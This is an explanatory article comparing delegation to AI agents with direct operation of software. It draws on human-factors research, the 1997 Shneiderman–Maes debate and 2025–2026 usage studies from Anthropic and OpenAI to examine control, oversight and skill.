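# Delegating to Software or Operating It: Effects on Control and Skill

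## What is the difference between delegating to software and operating it?

In direct operation, the user chooses each step, carries it out and sees its effect, whereas in delegation the user states a goal or task and the software chooses and carries out the steps. Most everyday software has required direct operation, such as opening a file, selecting a column or pressing a button. Delegation has become an everyday option with agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. Engineers and psychologists have studied delegation for much longer, in cockpits, control rooms and remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

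Suppose an administrator has to remove the inactive accounts from her company's computer system. If she does it by hand, she sorts the list of users by date of last login and goes through the accounts one at a time, looking at each before she decides to delete it. She chooses every step and sees every name, so she might notice that one dormant account belongs to a colleague on parental leave and that another runs the nightly backup. A mistake removes only one account, she knows which one, and she can restore it if the system keeps deleted accounts for a while. Going through four hundred accounts this way takes an afternoon, and her attention will probably not last that long.

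She can also write a script, a short program that goes through the list and deletes every account with no login in the past 180 days. She still chooses every step, but in advance and as a general rule. While the script runs, she sees only what she told it to print. A mistake in the rule now affects every matching account within seconds. For example, if new employees who have never logged in have an empty date, and the script treats an empty date as a very old one, it deletes all their accounts. But she can read the rule, try it on a copy, or have the script list the accounts before it deletes any. She can also restore deleted accounts if she saved them first.

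Or she tells an agent to "remove the inactive accounts". The agent finds the accounts, decides what "inactive" means, perhaps writes a script, runs it, and reports that 412 accounts are gone. The agent chose both the steps and the definition, and the definition mattered most. She sees a report and, if she looks for it, a log. What she can undo depends on the agent's choices, such as whether it disabled the accounts or deleted them. If it also wrote to the account holders, nobody can take those messages back.

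A script is hard to classify as either delegating or operating, because the person who writes it chooses every step but leaves the computer to carry them out. A person can therefore hand over the execution of a task while still deciding how it is done.

### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

The best-known style of direct operation is direct manipulation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, started from the observation that a few programs had delighted users while most met with grudging acceptance or hostility. The programs people loved were full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet Visicalc and video games, and he looked for what they had in common. His definition has four parts:

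- The object of interest is on the screen all the time.
- The user acts by physical movements or labelled buttons, without complex command syntax.
- Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect on the object is visible at once.
- A newcomer can do useful work with very little knowledge and add to it in layers.

His favourite illustration was driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the road swing round and adjusts. Shneiderman thought much office software of the time worked as if the driver had to type one command to turn left by 30 degrees and another to find out where the car was. The handbook chapter *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) points out that his later books dropped the fourth part of the definition. The shorter version is now in common use, which is slightly unfortunate because only the fourth part was about how a user gets better.

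Shneiderman claimed that direct operation lets novices learn quickly and experts work fast, and that users gain confidence because they start each action and can predict the response. His evidence was mostly users' enthusiasm, along with some measurements. In one dissertation, for example, tasks took half as long with full-screen editors as with editors that worked line by line. Those measurements compare two kinds of direct operation, so they do not show whether a person does better to operate or to delegate.

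*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) argues that such programs feel direct because they reduce the distance between a person's goal and the machine. It divides that distance into two gulfs. To cross the gulf of execution, the person has to turn an intention into actions that the system accepts. To cross the gulf of evaluation, the person has to work out from the display whether the goal has been reached. In one example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. The operator can work out the rate from a gauge that shows only the current level, but has to watch it, remember earlier readings and do the subtraction. A display of the rate of change removes that work.

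Either the designer bridges each gulf by building a better interface, or the user bridges it by learning. An expert in the text editor vi told Hutchins and colleagues that he only had to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed the command. They did not accept that this made the interface direct, because practice had helped him cross the gulf faster without narrowing it. His feeling of directness came from his own learning rather than from the system.

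Delegation narrows the gulf of execution. To do the job by hand, the administrator has to translate one intention into several hundred clicks, and to write a script she has to translate it into dates and loops. She can give the agent the instruction more or less as she thinks it. Direct manipulation is a poor fit for her job because, as Hutchins and colleagues wrote, a repetitive operation is probably best left to a script, and direct manipulation has trouble distinguishing a single thing from a class of things. Inactive accounts are a class, which is harder to point at than a single account.

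Part of the gulf remains, because an interface that accepts any sentence doesn't help a user who doesn't know what she wants. The administrator, for example, may not have asked herself whether an account that only receives mail counts as inactive. She would have faced that question at the first such account if she were doing the work by hand, but with the agent she may never face it.

The gulf of evaluation can widen at the same time. When she deletes accounts by hand, she can see the list shrink. After the agent deletes them, she has to work out from a summary whether it removed the right 412, by a criterion she may never have stated. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish between interfaces that are a model world, in which the user acts on objects and watches them change, and those that are a conversation, in which the user and system exchange descriptions of a world that the interface doesn't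 show. An agent in a chat window is a conversation in this sense, because its report only describes the accounts.

Widening is a risk but not inevitable. The agent could first produce a table of every account it proposes to remove, with owner, last login and reason, which the administrator would check faster than the system's own list. But she has to ask for the table, or the designer has to have foreseen that she would need it.

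### Degrees of delegation

A person can delegate part of a task to software and do the rest. The standard way to describe these intermediate arrangements is a scale of ten levels of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced the scale. The table follows the condensed version that later writers usually cite, with the administrator's job added.

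| Level | What the computer does | With the inactive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | She finds and deletes each account |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | It lists every account and what she could do with it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers three possible cut-off dates, with the accounts each would remove |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes a single list for deletion |
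| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It deletes the list once she says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It deletes the list tonight unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It deletes the accounts and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It deletes the accounts and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the deletions it rates as unusual |
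| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It deletes accounts and gives her no say |

Some steps between levels are larger than others. At level 5, the software waits for the administrator's approval, but at level 6 it removes the accounts if she doesn't respond, for example because she is at lunch. From level 7 upwards, she can no longer prevent the removal and can only repair the result afterwards.

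A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. The script reads the dates and does the deleting without help, which suggests a high level of automation, but a person made the decision it applies. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by splitting a task into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The script automates the first and last stages almost completely and leaves the decision rule to its author.

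Familiar tools fall at different places on this grid. A search engine heavily automates the early stages by gathering and ranking pages, which few people could do themselves. At the decision stage it offers a shortlist, roughly level 3, and it leaves the action to the user. Few people would call this delegation, although a user who never looks past the first results has let the ranking determine her options.

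Autocomplete automates more, but only for a small piece of text. The textbook chapter *Automation* gives phrase completion and typing correction on phones as examples of AI taking over part of a task. A completion of three or four words that appears in grey and is entered with a keypress is level 5. A correction that replaces a word without asking is level 7. Neither worries people much, because they can see the change and undo it with the backspace key. In that respect, autocomplete still meets Shneiderman's conditions for direct manipulation.

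An agent can go through all four stages many times in one task, and its level depends largely on its permissions. Many agents use approval prompts, which are requests for permission to take one particular action. An agent that asks before deleting works at level 5 for the deletion, but it may well have worked at level 7 or 8 a minute earlier, when it decided what "inactive" meant. In that case, the administrator approves the deletion without having seen the decision that determined what would be deleted. Without the prompts, the same agent works at level 7 throughout the task.

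The grid is better at describing designs than at predicting what people will do with them. In a reply to the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often don't match real work. Parasuraman and colleagues had stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing part of it. A person at level 7 has a different job from a person at level 1, not just fewer steps to carry out.

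### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

In two public debates in 1997, Shneiderman defended direct manipulation against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents. The first was at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January, and the second was in Atlanta in March. The edited transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), is still the clearest statement of what each side feared and wanted.

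Maes used "agent" to mean software that knows a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the interests change. Most of her examples watched and recommended. Letizia, for instance, looked ahead through the links on a web page for things its user might like. Kasbah, by contrast, acted for its user by haggling over prices. A student could tell it to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12, accepting no less than $9, and lowering the price only near the end.

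Shneiderman argued that users who can see the objects and predict what their actions will do feel in control, and that people who are in control can take responsibility for the result. If they can't predict what will happen, they can't take that responsibility. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper from the same year, he doubted that software could easily determine what users intend, or that vague statements of goals would usually be effective. If a system makes a surprising change, users stop to find out what happened and begin to worry about the next one. He also complained that advocates of agents avoided the question of who is to blame for a failure, and that their designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent.

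For repetitive work, his alternative was to let users record their own steps and replay them. A driver does this on a small scale by tuning a car radio to a station and holding down a button to store it. Like the author of the script, users of such tools still decide what to do but let the software carry it out.

Shneiderman also argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. Some odd yellow lines on the plot looked like a bug in the program, until a few clicks showed that they were drug arrests from one county on one day, all processed together. The administrator who notices the backup account while scrolling also finds something nobody had asked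 about.

Maes answered that the conditions direct manipulation had been designed for were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, one trained person had used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. Now computers gave access to a network that changed constantly, the typical user could not program a video recorder, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that a person with too much to do eventually has to delegate, as professors do to students. She wrote in her statement for the Atlanta session that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*).

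Her replies to two objections have lasted better than her examples. The first objection was that delegation means giving up all control, and she replied that it means giving up some. She does not know how her mechanic will repair her car and does not mind, as long as the job is done more or less satisfactorily. The second was that agents make users stupid, and she partly agreed. Someone who never fixes a car never learns how, she said, but that does no harm if a mechanic is always available, and it leaves time to learn other things. The first reply assumes that the owner can tell whether the repair was satisfactory, and the second that a mechanic will be there when the car breaks down.

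Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that users must be able to bypass the agent, and that an agent works only if its user can understand it and never feels out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written her last slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, welcoming clever algorithms below the surface as long as the surface stayed predictable, just as a car's engine adjusts itself while the pedal keeps doing the same thing. Two years later, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz developed this compromise into principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, including a rule for when software should act.

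Shneiderman and Maes disagreed partly because they had different cases in mind. Maes observed that his users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were amateurs on the web. When someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she had deliberately worked on problems where an error does little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Suggesting the wrong web page is an error of this kind. This limit was an important part of her defence, and agents that delete accounts or send mail fall well outside it.

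Maes and Shneiderman did not settle the question of responsibility. Maes thought people should answer for their agents, and did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than common to all software. Shneiderman unintentionally supplied a good counterexample. At the Atlanta session, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers, at the centre of the frame. With a manual lens, only the colleague could have been to blame, but Shneiderman divided the blame among himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for pointing and shooting, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no feedback.

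Neither side brought much evidence. In his paper, Shneiderman reported that people found homes and films faster with his sliders than with typed questions, but that result is about looking things up. His remark that pilots switch off automatic devices they cannot predict was an anecdote. He ended the debate by pleading with the audience to study real users doing real tasks.

### Is stating the outcome a new kind of interface?

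A quarter of a century later, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023) declared in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* that the change Maes had called for was under way. He divided the history of computing into three paradigms. In batch processing, from about 1945, users handed in a complete set of instructions on punched cards and collected the result later. From about 1964, they gave one command at a time and looked at the result before giving the next. Nielsen put both command lines and graphical interfaces in this second paradigm, since clicking an icon is also a command. With generative AI, users state the outcome they want but not how to get it. Nielsen called this "intent-based outcome specification" and said that it completely reverses the locus of control. His example was a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet, which would have taken hundreds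 of commands in Photoshop and now took one sentence.

This history is too neat. Shneiderman's 1983 article already praised Query-by-Example, a database system in which the user stated the outcome by typing an example of the answer into an empty table, and the system found the matching records. Products that answered plain-English questions about a database were on sale before 1997, and Shneiderman could list several that had failed. In *Direct manipulation*, a sidebar to a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts called natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect" and wondered which way of thinking about computers people would come to prefer. The instruction to Kasbah about the CD also has everything that Nielsen, in a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, requires of a usable intent: the outcome, the constraints, and the limits of what the software may do.

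Current models accept a much wider range of requests than earlier systems did. Query-by-Example accepted outcomes that fit in a table and Kasbah accepted a price, whereas a current model accepts a sentence about almost anything, from somebody with no training. That is a very large practical change, and it probably justifies the excitement, though not the word "first". The relation between person and machine is still the one Sheridan and Verplank described in 1978. Nielsen comes close to saying so in the later essay, which describes the user as moving from operator to supervisor, a role that human-factors researchers have studied for decades.

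"Completely reverses" is also an overstatement. Nielsen was unhappy with the cowboy's space suit and wanted another round, which is the older kind of turn-taking, though he thought the tools of the day supported it badly. He also doubted that everyone would find it easy to state outcomes, and guessed that half the population of rich countries could not write well enough to get good results from the chatbots of 2023. If he was right, the gulf of execution had narrowed for fluent writers but stayed wide for others. He predicted a hybrid in which graphical interfaces survive in a smaller role.

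Nielsen's later essay focuses on the gulf of evaluation. He writes that execution now takes little effort and that checking the result has become the bottleneck. Undo is harder once an agent has sent an email or changed a shared document. Agents that run for hours have also brought back the punched-card era's long waits without feedback, so the three ages look more like options that designers keep returning to. These are an experienced designer's judgements, and the essay offers no measurements to support them, but they are what one would expect from the 1985 account of the two gulfs.

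### Control, oversight and skill

Handing work over to software can affect a person's control, oversight and skill. Control is the power to determine the result, and also the steps when they matter. For the administrator, this means ensuring that the software deletes the accounts she intended. Oversight is watching, checking, stopping or correcting what the software does, and it is the main means of control left to someone who no longer performs the steps. Skill is what she can do herself, such as writing the query, recognising a backup account by its name or restoring a deleted user.

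Aviation has long treated control and skill as connected. A design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users keep an active role at every level of automation, because people who are less involved may understand the state of the system less well, respond more slowly in an emergency, and lose knowledge or skill in the long run.

Control and skill are connected, but one can change without the other. The person who writes the script keeps her skill and her control over the rule, though she sees very little while it runs. An administrator who clicks through forty approval prompts has many chances to oversee the work but gets no practice in managing accounts. The car owner in Maes's example gets the car she wanted without ever acquiring the skill.

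The failures also differ. The administrator may not notice that the agent has deleted the wrong account. She may notice that the agent has stopped halfway but be unable to take over, a difficulty central to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. Or, after two years, she may no longer remember how to do the job by hand. Her successor, who has only ever asked the agent, never learned to do it by hand.

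## Are users delegating more than they used to?

How common these failures become depends partly on how much work people hand over. Usage logs from companies that sell AI models show that in 2025 and 2026, a small but fast-growing group of users handed agents more and larger tasks, above all in programming. The trend is much weaker in ordinary chat. The logs leave out what people do by hand, so they can't show how far AI has replaced menus and buttons.

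### Automation and augmentation in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For each edition from September 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and had Claude sort them by how the user and the model worked together.

Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It also covers feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and comments on the result, for example by asking for a more casual email. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user asks for an explanation, works through a task with Claude in several rounds, or asks for comments on their own work.

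*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August, which seemed to show a rapid move towards delegation. For the first time, automation was more common than augmentation. Three months later, much of the rise had reversed, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026).

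| Conversations on Claude.ai | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The remaining few per cent fit neither group. Anthropic suggested that people had gone back to working alongside the model because of new features, such as a memory that lasts between conversations. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, and that the August figure had made it look faster than it was.

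That trend is hard to be sure of because the classifier changed over the same period. When Appel and colleagues used an older version of Claude to re-sort the August conversations, it classified 45% as automation instead of 49%. The rise over the whole year, from 41% to 45%, is no larger than that difference. With the older version, they still found a significant increase in directive use by August, across many occupations, so the 2025 rise was probably real. It is less clear how much of the rise remained by November, because Anthropic had switched to a third version by then.

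In the next edition, augmentation rose slightly further, to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) also noted in that edition that coding was moving from Claude.ai, where people tended to work with the model, to more automated products such as Claude Code, its programming agent. A programmer who used to go back and forth with the chatbot and now gives whole tasks to the agent is delegating more, but drops out of the Claude.ai data. Delegation could therefore have grown a good deal elsewhere even if the Claude.ai figures are flat.

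Experience with Claude doesn't seem to make people delegate more either. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it to finish, and more likely to work in rounds. This contradicts Appel and colleagues' earlier suggestion that people might be learning to trust the model with complete tasks. Similarly, Appel and colleagues found more augmentation in countries that use Claude heavily than in countries that use it little, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks.

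These comparisons are between different people, not the same people over time. Early users may always have worked this way, those who got poor results may have left, and those who most wanted to delegate may have moved to Claude Code.

A conversation can also count as automation without the user having delegated much. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is directive because one message is enough, but leaves Claude few decisions. An instruction to "remove the inactive accounts" would probably get the same label, even though the software would have to decide what "inactive" means. For this reason, the January edition added an autonomy score, Claude's rating from 1 to 5 of how much decision-making the user left to the model.

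The two measures can show opposite trends in delegation. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation and the average autonomy score on Claude.ai both rose slightly, meaning that people worked back and forth with the model a little more often but also left it a little more to decide.

The Index has a separate series for Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude. Automation made up 77% of API use in August 2025 and about three quarters in November. These figures are a poor measure of how people behave because each record is a single request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so most of the back-and-forth that would count as augmentation is missing. Claude Code also sends its requests through the API, and it splits one job into many small calls. Automation in this series fell sharply in February 2026, but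 more coding was moving into the series at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence that businesses had begun to delegate less.

### One blog post in two products

The June 2026 edition compares products instead of giving a new overall split for chat. Anthropic found that when people produced a blog post or article in chat or in Cowork, a newer product in which Claude can work on a task for hours, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

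Claude Code also had higher autonomy scores for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. The average gap was 0.37 points on the five-point scale. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. Claude Code users choose the most capable models far more often, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, which was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models.

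Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This seems plausible, since a chat interface stops for a reply after every answer, whereas an agent keeps going until it has finished. But people weren't assigned to products at random. Somebody who opens a programming agent to write a blog post may already have a folder of notes and a fixed routine, or may not want to go through 13 rounds. Anthropic also grouped Cowork with chat, although Cowork is built for long tasks, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate chatting from delegating.

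A single prompt also doesn't mean that the user accepted the result unchanged, because she could have rewritten half the post in her own editor and the session log wouldn't show it.

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update. The company's later studies cover other subjects. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. One person can run several agents at once, so the ratio doesn't show what share of the work agents did. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, is mainly about hiring and how jobs are being reorganised.

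### Codex and the share of tokens

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the largest study of users moving from chat to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for programming and later extended to other office work. The study compared people with personal accounts, people whose employers have business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

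Their main measure is Codex's share of all the output tokens that people generate with Codex and ChatGPT together. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes. In June 2026 the three populations looked like this:

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
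| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Among personal accounts, fewer than one user in a hundred used Codex, yet Codex produced about a sixth of the text (first two rows of the table). The average Codex user must therefore have generated at least twenty times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT.

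Part of the reason is that a few heavy users dominate any total. Codex accounted for 26.8% of output tokens for the average engineer with a business account, but 88.3% for all such engineers combined. In legal jobs, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. The lower figures are averages of each person's share, so everyone has equal weight. The higher figures are shares of all tokens, so someone who runs an agent all day can outweigh dozens of colleagues who never open it.

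Agents also use more text per job than chatbots. Suppose the administrator with the inactive accounts asks a chatbot how to find them and gets a 300-token answer. The next month she gives the whole job to an agent, which uses 30,000 tokens to read the user list, write and test a script, and report back. She used the agent for one of the two jobs, but it accounts for 99% of the tokens.

A token share overstates how many people have changed their habits, and probably also how many tasks they have handed over. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which puts Codex at 64% of its enterprise customers' tokens in June 2026, calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value but a useful proxy for depth of use. Token growth inside OpenAI shows that this proxy is loose. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November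 2025, but the amount of legal work presumably grew by less.

Counting users avoids these problems, but using Codex is not quite the same as delegating. In one week of June, 60.3% of Codex exchanges and 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges involved at least one outside tool, such as a web search or a command run on the computer. Some people use Codex as a chatbot, and some already get ChatGPT to act for them. Johnston and colleagues point out that tool use is also only a rough sign of delegation.

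### Larger tasks, new users and parallel agents

Task length is a closer measure of what people delegate. Johnston and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI. They used a random sample of 0.1% of personal accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data. In December 2025, 35.4% of the active Codex users in the sample made at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

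The estimates probably contain a good deal of error, but the rise is steep enough to hold up despite it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) checked the estimates against 1,000 programming-contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. A precisely stated contest problem is not much like a day of office work, and the paper advises readers to treat the thresholds as directional rather than exact.

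The measure also counts any user who makes at least one request above the threshold. Someone who makes a hundred requests a month is more likely to make a large one than someone who makes five, so the share can rise because people use Codex more, even if their typical request stays the same size.

Users can stay closely involved in a long task. Requests for more than an hour of work were over twice as common in the first message of a Codex session as in the fourth, which suggests that people ask for something large and then correct it in smaller steps. The evidence from Claude is clearer. Anthropic estimated that the average Claude.ai task in November 2025 would take a person 3.1 hours without AI, compared with 1.7 hours for tasks sent through the API, yet people on Claude.ai were far more likely to go back and forth with Claude during the task.

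Codex has also spread well beyond programmers. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of users who were not developers grew 137-fold among personal accounts, 189-fold among business accounts and 12-fold inside OpenAI. These multiples are large mostly because there were so few such users at the start. Among enterprise customers, the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs grew 108-fold between February and June, but Codex still produced only 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens. Codex began as a tool for people who type commands, and during the same months OpenAI released desktop apps and opened it to free accounts. Some of the growth therefore came from wider access rather than a change in what people wanted.

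Running agents in parallel is perhaps the clearest departure from older ways of using a computer, because a person with three agents working on three tasks cannot watch every step of each. More than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in the week. Parallel use was much more common among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% of whom ran five or more at once. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time.

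The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for two and a half hours on the day studied, while the heaviest 1% used about 71 hours of agent time a day. OpenAI's workers have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the product. Johnston and colleagues, all of whom worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, say these workers don't represent the typical organisation, but present them as a forecast of what may come when few obstacles remain.

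The growing use of skills in Codex is one sign that users want a say in the method as well as the result. Skills are reusable instructions that people can save, such as a team's rules for drawing charts. The share of users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. OpenAI supplies many ready-made skills, but people who write their own decide part of the method, much as the author of a script does.

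### Consumer agents

Outside work, agents became widely available only in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for people paying $100 a month, and opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent, Dots, that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The refund is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the user has to approve it. But Dots searched without being asked, so it is closer to the software that Pattie Maes described in 1997 than to a tool that waits for instructions.

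Forlini doesn't say how many people use Dots. OpenAI announced on the same day that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). The subscriber count is a rough guide to how many people could try a Dot, but not to how many have given one a task.

Better figures are available for Muse, Meta's rival agent. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer used it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that about a quarter of the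 people who had created a Muse used it every day, according to a Ukrainian report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

In 2026 most people who used AI were still chatting with it. Three million people is a fast start for a new product, but it is only 0.25% of ChatGPT's weekly users. In the Codex study, fewer than 1% of personal accounts used the agent.

### From chat to agents, or from menus to agents?

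Codex's share of tokens is a share of AI use only, so even a complete move from chat to agents would not show that people had stopped operating software themselves. An accountant who spends seven hours in a spreadsheet and ten minutes with Codex counts as 100% agentic, because the spreadsheet doesn't appear in the log. Her share would still be 100% if she gave up the spreadsheet and spent the whole day with Codex.

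Suppose the administrator deletes inactive accounts by hand in 2023, so no AI company has a record of it. In 2025 she asks a chatbot to explain how to write a script for the job, and the Index counts the conversation as learning, a form of augmentation. In 2026 she gives the job to an agent, and the Index counts automation. The Index includes her move from augmentation to automation but misses the larger change, from doing the job by hand to using AI at all, because it has no record of her work before she used AI. The logs can therefore understate the move away from direct operation as easily as they can overstate it.

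Users also delegate some work that they never did themselves. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of what its employees in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. If a recruiter who has never written programs has an agent write one, she is delegating a task without giving up any work she used to do. Anthropic had Claude estimate whether users could have done their tasks without it. Claude estimated that they could have for 96% of requests about everyday personal matters and 82% of requests about software. If those estimates are roughly right, nearly a fifth of the software requests were for things the user could not have done alone.

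Researchers would need to record the same people's clicks, keystrokes and prompts over several years to measure the shift properly. Surveys give some background. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, twice as many as in 2023. The poll doesn't show how the other 60% used software, but they weren't knowingly delegating work to an AI agent.

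The best evidence that delegation is replacing hands-on work comes from programming. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sarkar, which used data from an AI-assisted programming platform and found that agents shift work from typing code to delegating it. Such a platform suits this comparison because it can record both activities, but its users are probably keener on AI than most people. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* also states that many developers no longer write code by hand. The company's token counts could not establish this, but the claim is consistent with Sarkar's result.

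The evidence from other office work is thinner and suggests a smaller change. Johnston and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Dillon and others (2025), which gave some workers an AI tool built into their email, meetings and documents. These workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones. The tool was an assistant rather than an agent that takes over whole jobs, so an experiment with the agents of late 2026 might well have different results.

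## What do people gain, and what do they lose control over, when they delegate?

People who delegate a task have less to do in the software, though they don't necessarily finish sooner. The agent makes choices they would otherwise have made, such as which files to change and when to stop. They may not realise which choices they have handed over until they see the result, and some object to the agent's methods even when it did the job well.

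### Fewer clicks in about the same time

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) compared delegation with direct operation in an experiment reported in *Delegating or Doing?*. They built a web application for managing posts, user accounts and roles, and added a chat assistant that could perform the same operations as the buttons. Seventy-three undergraduates worked through 16 short tasks, such as updating a profile, deleting a post or counting the users of one nationality.

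Of these students, 23 had only the ordinary interface. Another 25 also had the assistant and could use whichever they liked. The experimenters asked the remaining 25 to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but these students could still work by hand.

| Average per task | Interface only | Free choice | Asked to prefer the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
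| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

The group that was supposed to prefer the assistant clicked 43% less than the group without one, but the three groups' times did not differ reliably. With only about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in time. Scrolling fell less consistently than clicking. Dizon and colleagues suggest that the assistant took over giving commands but not the reading that comes first.

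They did not test why fewer clicks failed to save time. The measured time included typing the request and waiting for the model, and for a job that takes under a minute, writing a clear sentence can probably take as long as ten clicks. Delegating could save much more time for the administrator with four hundred inactive accounts, who can replace an afternoon of clicking with one sentence.

Students also delegated less than you would expect from the group names. In the two groups with an assistant, they averaged well under one message per task, and asking students to prefer the assistant raised its use only modestly. The experiment therefore compares no delegation with occasional delegation. The few messages still saved a lot of clicking, because one successful request replaces finding, opening and changing a record.

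Dizon and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in how much students used the assistant for different operations, though they had expected less use for riskier ones. Students sent 0.39 messages per task for deleting, which the researchers had ranked as the riskiest operation, and the same number for looking something up. They sent 0.35 for creating a record and 0.25 for updating one.

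Whether students used the assistant depended much more on the student than on the operation. Differences between students accounted for about half the variance in use, with some students using it for many tasks and others hardly at all. Dizon and colleagues suspect that some people are generally more ready to trust machines than others, but they didn't measure trust.

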